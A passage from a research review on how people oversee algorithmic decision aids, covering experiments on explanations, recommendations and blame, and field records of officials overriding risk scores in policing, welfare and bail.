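| Explanation only | 221 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three designs improved the answers people gave while they had help. Only the explanation-only design led to more learning than simple feedback, and the result held in a replication. The effect was small to medium, but it suggests that people read an explanation more carefully when they need it to reach an answer. Answering first did not have this benefit, perhaps because participants could accept or reject the recommendation without studying the reasons for it.

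The simulated AI was always right, so the experiment does not show whether careful readers would catch a false explanation. A false explanation might even mislead them more than it misleads people who skim, because they could apply it to later decisions. For example, a careful reader who absorbed the false claim that avocados contain little fat could misjudge every later meal with avocado in it, rather than just one.

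It is also unclear how much judgment the design leaves to the person. If only one of the two meals contains avocado and the question is about fat, the explanation makes the answer almost obvious. The design adds a step of reasoning between the text and the decision, much as the flag did in the hotline experiment.

### Evidence for and against

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposes "evaluative AI", in which the decision maker picks a hypothesis, such as pneumonia, and asks the program for the evidence for and against it. The program may filter out unlikely options, but it need not recommend any of those that remain. ConfGuide also presents both sides, but it chooses which diagnoses to argue about, whereas Miller wants the person to control that choice.

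Tests of the idea have produced conflicting results. In the more favourable one, *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), Le and others asked 302 people online to judge whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw an AI model's prediction and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence but not the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against each of the three prices.

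| What participants saw | Gave the model's answer when it was wrong | Gave a different answer when it was right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.29 |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.30 |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.27 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between people's stated confidence and the actual outcome, so lower is better and confident mistakes raise it the most. People who saw evidence on all three prices did best and took no longer than the others. The second group did worst at using the model when it was right, apparently because they struggled to tell which price the evidence supported. Simply deleting the verdict from a recommendation can therefore leave people with a text they cannot use.

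But the researchers had selected houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which favours any design that weakens its influence. Compared with the recommendation, evidence on all three prices lowered people's accuracy by 6.6 percentage points when the model was right and raised it by at most 20.6 points when the model was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a better model, the recommendation would produce more correct answers than the evidence once the model's error rate fell below about a quarter.

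*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 375 people in Germany estimated how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income. The AI model used was right in 15 of 20 cases. People in the evaluative AI group could click to see the evidence for and against. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people working alone and 0.173 for people who received only a recommendation. Answering "50 per cent" every time would have scored 0.25. Differences of this size could be due to chance, but they give no sign that evaluative AI helped.

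Participants in the evaluative AI group, who saw evidence without a recommendation, took 52 seconds per case, compared with 41 for those who saw only a recommendation. Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative AI group opened all the evidence in every round. When asked how they had decided, people in this group mentioned an average of 1.6 facts about the individuals, such as age or education, while people working alone mentioned 3.1. Kornowicz suggests that participants may have left some of the thinking to the AI. They may also have described the evidence instead of listing the facts behind it.

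The two experiments differed in their tasks, payments and displays, so the model's error rate may not fully explain why their results disagree. A later experiment suggests that measuring accuracy alone can also miss changes in how people judge. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people in the United Kingdom whether a given theme was present among 16 words, some chosen to mislead. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy was similar in every condition, but the designs affected how much evidence people needed before they said yes.

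Signal detection theory measures this threshold with a number called the criterion. At 0, a person is neutral between yes and no, and a higher number means more reluctance to say yes. People without AI had an estimated criterion of 1.16, so they leaned toward no. A recommendation lowered the criterion by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation by 0.34. Letting people explore the evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which was not distinguishable from no change. But people who explored the evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who received only a recommendation.

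Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", but a lower threshold is not always worse. Unaided, participants were so reluctant to say yes that the recommendation moved them closer to neutral. A hospital might welcome a similar shift in a radiologist, who would find more faint shadows but also raise more false alarms. The shift matters for responsibility because the radiologist might not know it had happened. If the display sets how much evidence she demands, whoever designed it has partly set her standard of judgment.

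The evidence that a design without a recommendation avoids this shift is suggestive at best. The reported tests compare each design only with no AI, and the change of 0.09 without a recommendation is about halfway between no change and the effect of a recommendation. Participants who knew more about such puzzles were no less prone to the shift, but they were still lay people.

### Advice only when it is likely to help

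People could also keep more of their independence if an algorithm advised them less often. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, had 1,096 people online estimate the risk that each of 50 criminal defendants would violate the terms of their release before trial. In the selective design, participants first made their own estimate. A second program then predicted whether the algorithm's estimate would be more accurate than theirs and displayed it only if so, which happened in 37 per cent of cases.

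Noti and Chen scored each estimate as 1 minus the squared error. People averaged 0.719 without advice, 0.770 when they always saw the algorithm's estimate after making their own, and 0.781 with selective advice. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. Unaided participants had little good judgment to protect, since they would have scored higher (0.75) by answering "50 per cent" for every defendant.

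Still, selective advice preserved one strength of unaided judgment. Unaided people gave a risk of zero in 10.5 per cent of cases, and they were more accurate than usual when they did. The algorithm never predicted zero. People who saw its estimate every time almost stopped predicting zero, even in their first guesses, while those who received selective advice did so in 11.0 per cent of cases.

When the advice differed from their own estimate, people with selective advice adopted it exactly 73.5 per cent of the time, compared with 30.5 per cent for people who saw advice in every case. Better timing may be part of the reason, but in another group, which received advice at random times, people who received it less often also followed it more. Selective advice thus seems to leave people's judgment more independent in most cases, but less independent in the cases where the machine intervenes.

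Selective advice also changed which mistakes people made. If an estimate above 30 per cent counts as high risk, people classified 23 per cent of harmless defendants as high risk with selective advice, compared with 38 per cent with constant advice. But they classified 51 per cent of violators as low risk, compared with 42 per cent with constant advice. A judge using such a system would make every decision, though the rule for when the system gives advice would affect whether her errors harmed defendants or the public. She might also take the absence of advice as approval, as the prescribers seem to have done when their software gave no warning.

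A more radical way to protect independence is to give all the guidance before people decide. Yang, Yamashita and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People*, used AI to show people which attributes had influenced their past judgments of others and how a fairer judge would weigh them. Participants then decided without assistance. Among 99 people prone to bias, the guidance reduced bias no more clearly than telling them how often they had rated men and women as high risk. But it prompted many to rethink their criteria, and most weighed the guidance before accepting any of it.

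### Physicians and language models

These experiments mostly used lay people and simple tasks. Trials with physicians are more realistic, but they usually compare a language model with no model, or good output with bad. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 per cent among those with access to a language model and 74 per cent among those with only conventional resources, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

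Those physicians could use the model as they liked, and their judgment stayed largely independent of it. That independence made them less accurate on these cases. Patients would have little reason to value it unless the physicians' own judgment caught problems that written cases leave out.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnostic study with 223 healthcare professionals, in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below its level without AI. A list of possible diagnoses is closer to guidance, because the doctor still has to choose. But in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, such lists helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased output greatly reduced the benefit. Offering several diagnoses does not protect a doctor if the list omits the right one or favors a wrong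 one.

Doctors may also fail to notice when AI influences their judgment. Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025) describe a crossover trial in which nearly half of the errors that clinicians made with AI were associated with its misleading influence. In interviews, the clinicians denied that it had misled them. A hospital therefore cannot rely on doctors' own reports to find out whether a guidance system leaves their judgment independent.

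Recent trials in Pakistan also examine wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) compares physicians who receive recommendations containing errors with physicians who receive error-free ones. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 to test whether a nudge would make them more discerning. The ClinicalTrialsFinder entry of the same name describes the nudge as information about the model's general accuracy, plus a colour-coded signal of its confidence in each case.

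In both trials, every physician receives recommendations, so neither tests whether withholding them would help. No published trial appears to have given some physicians a language model's diagnosis and others its description of the same patient, with matching errors in both. In the pneumonia example, the diagnosis would be a wrong "no pneumonia" and the description would leave out the shadow. Such a trial would test the designers' claim much more directly than any experiment so far.

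### Beyond a single session

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. Participants judged four incomes, eight emergency calls or 12 houses, whereas a radiologist may read thousands of scans with the same program. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from static written cases or structured tasks rather than consultations in which doctors are still gathering information.

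The advantage of describing over recommending could shrink over time. After a few hundred calls, the hotline participants might automatically treat "risk of violence" as an instruction to call the police. A doctor who learns that the phrase "increased opacity" usually comes before a diagnosis of pneumonia could do the same. Benk and Miller found that people who received recommendations lowered their thresholds between the first and second halves of just 20 trials. Experience could also help, since a doctor who sees confirmed diagnoses may learn what the program tends to miss. Single-session experiments cannot show which effect would be stronger, or whether doctors would lose skill over the years.

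The errors were also far more frequent than in a good medical product. The AI was wrong in a quarter of the meals and half of the houses, which gave people many chances to notice. If a program leaves out one shadow in several hundred scans, a doctor can go for weeks without a reason to doubt it. The participants also didn't have forty scans waiting or a patient who might die.

In all the experiments that compared descriptions or explanations with recommendations, however, participants could see the case itself, whether it was a call summary, a picture of a meal or a list of a house's features. They could disregard the machine because they had something else to judge by. The results therefore offer some support for guidance that accompanies the scan, but none for guidance that replaces it. The ward doctor who could not open the image would still have been unable to judge independently if the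 word "pneumonia" had been removed from the text.

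## Experiments on who feels responsible and who gets blamed

People may feel no less responsible for a result when a machine has narrowed their options. *Don't blame me*, the study of drone overseers, tested this with 274 people recruited online. Each watched ten short videos filmed by a delivery drone. In every video the drone ran into an emergency, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and an alarm handed control to the participant. Ten seconds later the screen listed six possible actions. A simulated AI greyed out any it classed as unsafe, leaving participants with one, two, four or all six, depending on their group. They had seven seconds to select one or reject them all.

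In the first nine emergencies, the AI left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone had at least one crash to judge. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

People with one action felt less responsible for the crash than people with two, four or six. They also saw a weaker causal link between their actions and the crash, and felt they had known less about it. Felt responsibility did not differ detectably among the groups with two, four and six actions, even though the AI had removed four of the six options for the group with two. The developer's rated responsibility did not change either, so people with one action did not shift responsibility to the company that built the system. The paper's abstract reports no change in the AI's rated responsibility,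 but its results section reports a difference between the groups with one and six actions.

In the tenth emergency, every action failed, so people who had six actions to choose from had no more power to prevent the crash than people who had one. Yet they felt more responsible for it. Their reaction is understandable, because some of the actions looked plausible and nobody could tell that all of them would fail. But it means that a person's sense of responsibility is poor evidence that they had control.

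### Pseudo-choices

Only the group with one available action made better decisions than the group with all six. That action was the right one, and participants could fail only by rejecting it or running out of time, so a machine that carried it out itself would have done at least as well. The researchers ask whether anyone should require human oversight in a system where restricting the overseer undermines her responsibility and her involvement adds so little.

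The researchers conclude that designers may remove ineffective options as long as a meaningful choice remains, but warn that designers could abuse this advice by offering pseudo-choices, which appear on the screen but cannot resolve the situation. Rejecting every action was a pseudo-choice, and participants chose it in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. Sterz, one of the researchers, had argued in earlier joint work that oversight based on pseudo-choices is neither effective nor morally responsible.

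Participants who were given only one action could reject it, but this choice was obviously empty and they still felt less responsible. In the tenth emergency, the other groups chose among options that looked real but were useless, and they did feel responsible. A company that wanted its overseers to accept blame would therefore do better to leave them a few plausible options than an approve button.

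ConfGuide's filter works somewhat like the greyed-out buttons. If the drone result carries over to radiology, a doctor left with about seven labels would feel as responsible as one with all 14, even for missing a pneumonia that the filter had already removed. The participants were not drone operators, though, and the crashes were not real. The sample was also sized to detect medium-sized effects, so the study could have missed a small difference in felt responsibility between people with two options and people with six.

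Feeling responsible may not make people more vigilant either. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving cars in which respondents generally accepted responsibility for operating the vehicle, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong. Those who trusted the system more were also less likely to stay aware of the road. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* raises a related concern about medicine, that clinicians who share a decision with several other parties may feel less accountable and check the AI's output less critically.

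### Jurors and the missed brain bleed

Other people judge the doctor after they know how the case ended. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and others, published in the journal *NEJM AI*, in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment, and the patient died. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the AI. These are the verdicts on the brain bleed:

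| What jurors learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| There was no AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist misses the bleed in every version of the case. Support for the defence was nearly 20 percentage points lower when an AI had found the bleed than when no AI was used. An AI that had also missed it gave the radiologist little protection by itself. The difference was six points, which could be due to chance because only about 260 people read each version.

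Bernstein calls the extra blame an "AI penalty" and suggests that people think of AI as magic that gets everything right. But some of the penalty is reasonable, because a correct warning is evidence that the bleed was visible and gave the radiologist a reason to look again. A doctor who dismissed a colleague's correct warning would probably also face more blame than one who got no warning.

The more often an AI raises false alarms, the less reason a radiologist has to trust its warning. If it flags half of all scans, the radiologist learns very little from a flag. Jurors would not know this from a single case, because patients sue over the warning that proved correct, not over the hundreds of false alarms that the radiologist rightly dismissed. Error rates give jurors some of the missing context. Telling jurors the false omission rate (third row), which is the share of the AI's negative results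 that are wrong, cut verdicts against the radiologist from a half to a third. Bernstein says that people who know the AI makes errors also have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it.

A doctor who relied on written guidance could use the same defence only if the supplier or the hospital had measured how often the guidance leaves out each finding.

How the radiologist uses the AI also affects the verdict. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up experiment in which 282 people read about the same brain bleed, this time always flagged by the AI. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it without AI and then again with the flag. In both versions, the radiologist reported no bleed. The study's preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified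 to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 jurors (75 per cent) sided against the radiologist who had read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (53 per cent) for the one who had read it twice. The second figure is close to the 56 per cent for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, although different people took part.

Jurors may have given the second radiologist credit for forming an independent judgment, or simply for looking twice. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the preprint's conclusion allows for both. A hospital that adopted double reading to protect its doctors would also need to make sure they read each scan carefully the first time. A doctor with forty scans waiting could glance at each for two seconds, record "no bleed", and then open the AI's result, and the records would still show that she had read every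 scan twice.

### Following and rejecting treatment advice

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how people judge a physician who accepts or rejects an AI system's advice about treatment. They recruited 2,000 adults in the United States and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose physician consulted an AI system about the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The system advised either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a non-standard dose five times as high. The physician either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. Higher ratings implied a lower risk of liability.

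Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new US participants, members of the German public, and German physicians. The table lists both sets of results by the dose the patient received.

| Participants | Standard dose, AI advised it | Standard dose, against AI advice | High dose, AI advised it | High dose, against AI advice |
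|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US public, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The published mean for German physicians judging the high dose on AI advice is 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

In 2020, participants rated the physician 1.22 points more favourably when the AI had supported the dose given, whether or not that dose was standard. They rated the physician 0.68 points more favourably for giving the standard dose, with or without the AI's support. Agreement with the AI thus affected their judgement nearly twice as much as whether the treatment was standard. They judged a physician who gave five times the usual dose on the AI's advice more favourably than one who gave the usual dose against its advice.

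Tacconelli and colleagues present their American results as a successful replication, and the pattern is the same. But the effect of the AI's support was only 0.42 points, about a third of its size in 2020, and the physician who gave the high dose on the AI's advice no longer had a clear advantage over the one who kept to the standard dose. Americans may have become less impressed by AI since 2020, or the two recruitment methods may have reached different kinds of people. Either way, anyone relying on the 2020 figures would overestimate how much following the AI's advice protects a physician.

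The German physicians' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas American malpractice cases go to lay juries. The physicians were more lenient overall than either public sample, but they still gave their lowest rating to the colleague who rejected standard advice and prescribed the high dose. They rated the two colleagues who accepted the AI's advice almost equally, even though one had prescribed five times as much of the drug. The AI's support had the least effect on the German public, raising their ratings by about 0.2 points on average.

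All these ratings concern one invented case, and the participants heard no expert witnesses. A real jury would probably hear one expert defend the AI's advice and another attack it. The participants rated how reasonable the decision was, so the table does not show how many would have found the physician liable.

### When people can blame the machine

The jurors in these experiments could judge only the doctor. When people can also blame the machine, they do so in some cases but not in others.

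Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, described to participants crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could take over, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants mainly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, participants blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine on a 100-point scale. Having a human as backup also seems to have reduced the blame placed on the machine. As main driver, the machine received 57 points of blame with a human backup and 68 with a machine backup in an otherwise identical crash.

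A missed pneumonia has the same structure if the program leaves out the shadow and the doctor then overlooks it. The car experiment suggests that people would blame the doctor more than the program, and would blame the program less than if it had worked alone, which is how a moral crumple zone would form. But the size of the effect is doubtful, because in a later study by the same team with 2,000 participants, the human received only 2.6 points more blame than the machine.

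Other researchers have found the opposite. Franklin and others reported that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. In the first study of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants judged an outcome involving both an AI system and its user. They rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. A fifth of them mentioned the AI's autonomy when explaining their answers. If people blame an AI because it is autonomous, they would place little blame on a program that only writes descriptions for a doctor.

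Even when people blame the AI, its user may not benefit. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault for harms involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. The jurors could blame the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. About 36 per cent of them gave some fault to the AI. The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim in between 27 and 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated this "blame leakage".

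Some leakage is arithmetic, because the shares must add up to 100. Suppose a juror gives the AI 30 per cent of the fault, the company 40, the user 20 and the victim 10. If the juror then spreads the AI's 30 per cent in proportion to the other shares, the user's share rises to 29 per cent and the victim's to 14, even though the juror thinks no worse of either. A juror who saw the AI as the company's product would move the whole 30 per cent to the company, but many jurors did not do this. A doctor may therefore be held responsible for fault that people first assigned to the AI.

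An adviser can also take a share of responsibility without sparing the decision maker any punishment. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior? (2025)*, participants judged people who had received advice from a human or an AI before choosing between selfish and generous behaviour. Following a human's advice made the decision maker seem less responsible than following an AI's, but did not reduce the punishment. When the advice was generous and the decision maker followed it, participants shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI, a difference of about 2.6 points that explained less than half a per cent of the variation in ratings. A doctor advised by an AI instead of a human might therefore seem more responsible for her decision but be punished little or no more.

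*From Assistance to Autonomy* summarises surveys in which the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often point to developers and institutions. A doctor who blames the program for a missed shadow on a scan may therefore find that few jurors agree.

### The incentive to follow the machine

If wrongly rejecting an AI's advice brings more blame than wrongly accepting it, the person making the final decision has a reason to accept the advice even when she thinks it is wrong. Suppose either mistake would harm a patient equally, and a jury would find against the doctor in 75 per cent of cases where she wrongly rejected the AI's answer and 50 per cent where she wrongly accepted it. These percentages resemble the brain-bleed verdicts, although that experiment did not test this exact choice. Let *p* be the probability she gives to the AI being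 wrong. Her risk of losing in court is *0.75(1 − p)* if she rejects its answer and *0.5p* if she accepts it, so she is less likely to lose by rejecting it only if *p* is above 0.6.

The patient would want her to reject the answer whenever *p* is above 0.5. So when the doctor puts the probability that the machine is wrong between 50 and 60 per cent, her interest conflicts with the patient's. She makes every final decision, but the prospect of blame has given the machine's opinion extra weight. The range is narrow with these numbers, and it would be narrower if the AI's support made as little difference as it did in the 2023 replication.

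The pressure on radiologists to agree with AI depends on which mistake people punish. Missing a bleed can kill a patient and lead to a lawsuit, whereas a false alarm usually leads to further tests. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says in Penn State's account that radiologists risk too much by disagreeing with AI, and that patients suffer the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary follow-up as a result. A radiologist who wants to avoid blame therefore has the strongest reason to accept the AI's warnings. Accepting its negative results protects her less, since half of the jurors still found against a radiologist when the AI had missed the bleed too.

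The psychiatrists and other physicians in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* already worry about legal risk when their own assessment of a patient differs from the AI's recommendation. Tacconelli and colleagues expect such concerns to reach doctors indirectly, through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers. But none of these experiments recorded a doctor changing a decision to avoid blame. They show that the judgments of people acting as jurors or experts give doctors a reason to do so, but not how often doctors act on it.

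Doctors also have good reasons to follow an accurate machine, and a law that punished them for ignoring good advice might save lives. The incentive to follow the machine becomes harmful when the doctor has seen something the machine could not, which is when a human final decision is supposed to be most valuable. A hospital could weaken this incentive by recording the doctor's reasons for disagreeing, and how often the machine's warnings are wrong, before anyone knows the outcome.

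No published juror study appears to have compared guidance with a recommendation. In the medical experiments described here, the AI flagged an abnormality, missed one or advised a treatment, so jurors could always see whether the doctor had agreed with it. A guidance-based design offers no verdict, which might free the doctor from the penalty for contradicting the AI. It might also remove her protection, because she could no longer tell a jury that the AI had agreed with her, and the developer could truthfully say that its program never proposed a diagnosis.

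The wording of the guidance could still count against her. If it mentions an "increased opacity" and she signs "no pneumonia", a lawyer can present the phrase as a warning she ignored. A program like ConfGuide records an argument against her decision, whichever way she decides. Researchers could test how jurors respond to the same missed pneumonia when it follows a wrong recommendation and when it follows an incomplete description.

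## Observations of officials who may overrule an algorithm

Police officers, caseworkers and judges in several countries have worked for years with algorithms that score a case but do not decide it. Unlike laboratory experiments, records of their decisions show what people do when a woman's safety or a defendant's freedom is at stake. Most of these systems produce a score or a recommendation instead of written guidance, so they are probably a harder test of whether people remain the decision makers.

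### Police in Spain and job centres in Poland

Spanish police use a system called VioGén, launched in 2007, to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. An officer then chooses protection to match the score, from occasional discreet checks to an alarm button. Officers can raise the score by hand if they think the danger is greater than it indicates. But according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, a 2014 study found that officers kept the automatic score in 95 per cent of cases. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) attributes the same figure to Spanish officials, though it may come from the same study.

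The main drawback of overriding the algorithm seems to be the time it takes officers. They raise the score less often when they feel overworked, according to an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI. That finding comes from an unrepresentative sample.

Current or former partners have killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment. The Star cites a judicial review of 98 of these killings, in which 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low risk. To judge the scores by this count, we would need to know how many of all assessed women receive such low ones. If 85 per cent did, the women with higher scores would have been more than four times as likely to be killed. We also can't tell from the count whether the officers had evidence that contradicted the score, and we would need to know that before blaming them for accepting it.

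Officers also get little feedback that would make them doubt a low score. About 8 per cent of the women rated at negligible risk later reported further harm, so an officer who accepts that rating usually hears nothing more. Most of the women cannot point out a mistake either, because only 35 per cent knew their score, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. Eticas, which audits algorithms, had repeatedly offered the Spanish ministry a free internal audit since 2018. The ministry welcomed the idea but did not act on it.

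Polish job centres had an even lower override rate. From 2014 to 2019, software sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. It used a secret formula to score eight answers from existing records and 16 from an interview with a caseworker, then recommended a profile. People in the third profile lost access to nearly all the usual programmes. The ministry had planned to put about a fifth of the unemployed in this profile, but HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, puts the actual share at 33 per cent. Poland had about two million registered unemployed when work on the system began.

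Caseworkers made the final decision and had to justify it only if they departed from the recommendation, which they did in fewer than 4 per cent of cases. Yet in an official evaluation reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted it changed.

*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) examines why staff who were critical of the algorithm so rarely overruled it. One reason is that some changed its inputs instead. A caseworker who thought someone belonged in the second profile could change answers in the questionnaire until the software assigned that profile. The record would then show that she had accepted the recommendation, although she had decided the case herself. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) adds that research on over-reliance has concentrated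 on people's cognitive limits and neglected their circumstances, including policy, the organisation they work for, professional norms and the technology itself.

Caseworkers could correct one person's profile, but they could not change the ministry's decision about roughly how many people each profile should contain. They objected, but the government withdrew the system only after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in a statute which personal data the system could use.

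### What an override rate can show

Suppose an algorithm scores 1,000 cases and gets 50 of them wrong. Three officers handle the same cases.

| Officer | Overrides | Algorithm's errors corrected | New errors added | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Studies every case and judges it correctly | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides 50 scores at random | 50 | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | About 95 |

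The second and third officers both have an override rate of 5 per cent, the rate reported for VioGén, but one has removed every error and the other has nearly doubled the number of errors. If the algorithm had made no errors, the officer who studied every case would have had the same override rate, zero, as the one who accepts every score. A low override rate is therefore compatible with blind deference, independent judgment that happens to agree, and the kind of workaround Polish caseworkers used. The ResQu score has the same weakness.

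Cases in which the displayed score is known to have been wrong are more informative, because researchers can check whether people followed it. An agency could find such cases by recalculating old scores, identifying those based on faulty data, and looking at what officers did. It could not ethically create them by showing police a false score for a woman in danger. Researchers can also display the score in a random half of cases and compare the decisions made with and without it. This shows how much the score changes decisions, whether or not it is correct.

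Time per case is easier to collect. An officer who accepts a score five seconds after opening a ten-page file cannot have read the file, and the same reasoning applies to a doctor who signs insurance denials in bulk. But a long time proves little, because an officer might spend ten minutes looking for reasons to agree with the score, or leave the file open while answering the phone.

### The Allegheny County hotline

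Screeners at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that condenses hundreds of items from official records into a score from 1 to 20. If the tool predicts an especially high risk that a child will have to leave home, it labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", but a screener can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

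A technical fault then caused some database queries to wrongly return zeros, so the tool displayed some scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

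| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All reports, before and after the tool | About 45% |
| Recalculated score warranted the mandatory label, before the tool | 58% |
| Recalculated score warranted the mandatory label, after the tool | 71% |
| Tool displayed the mandatory label | 66% |
| Tool displayed the mandatory label by mistake | 57% |

Screeners overrode the mandatory label in about a third of cases, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. When the label was a mistake, they overrode it in 43 per cent of cases, which is only a modest improvement. They still investigated most of the families the tool had wrongly flagged, but some of those investigations may have been reasonable, since the displayed scores were usually close to the correct ones.

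The screeners were much better at noticing risk that the tool had missed. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. They investigated reports that should have carried the mandatory label about equally often whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

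This is the best field evidence that people can use an algorithm and still make the decisions themselves. The screeners' decisions followed the risk scores more closely after the tool was introduced, so they were not simply ignoring it, but they still caught many of its mistakes.

A "mistake" here is a displayed score that differs from the one the model would have calculated with the right data, and even a correctly calculated score can be wrong about the danger to a child. But the results of the investigations support the screeners' judgment. Among investigated reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, and for 15 per cent of the others.

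De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners did well because they knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records themselves, so a false zero in the tool's data did not hide the true figure from them. The ward doctor, by contrast, could not open the image. The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, and it is unclear whether people hired later would do as well.

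Yet the screeners apparently never discovered the fault that was causing the tool's wrong scores. They kept correcting individual cases until the county found and fixed it, which suggests that someone can make good decisions in individual cases without being able to tell that a system is failing.

A later study of the same hotline (Fogliato and De-Arteaga, 2022) again found that screeners were less likely to follow miscalculated scores. It also found that racial and socioeconomic disparities were substantially smaller in the screeners' decisions than if the algorithm had decided alone.

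### Judges and the personal cost of a mistake

Bail decisions in Kentucky offer some evidence on whether people actually follow a machine to avoid blame, which the juror experiments could not show. The state's judges already saw a score for the risk that a defendant would commit an offence or fail to appear in court before trial. *Algorithmic Help* (Plausibly Exogenous, 2023) explains that in June 2011 the judges also began to receive a recommendation, but only for defendants who scored below a cut-off. This change lets researchers separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the information behind it.

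Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright argues that the recommendation made a mistake less damaging to the judge. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, the judge can say that she followed official advice. In the 2024 version of the paper, Albright called this "reputational cover" and put the effect at 50 per cent.

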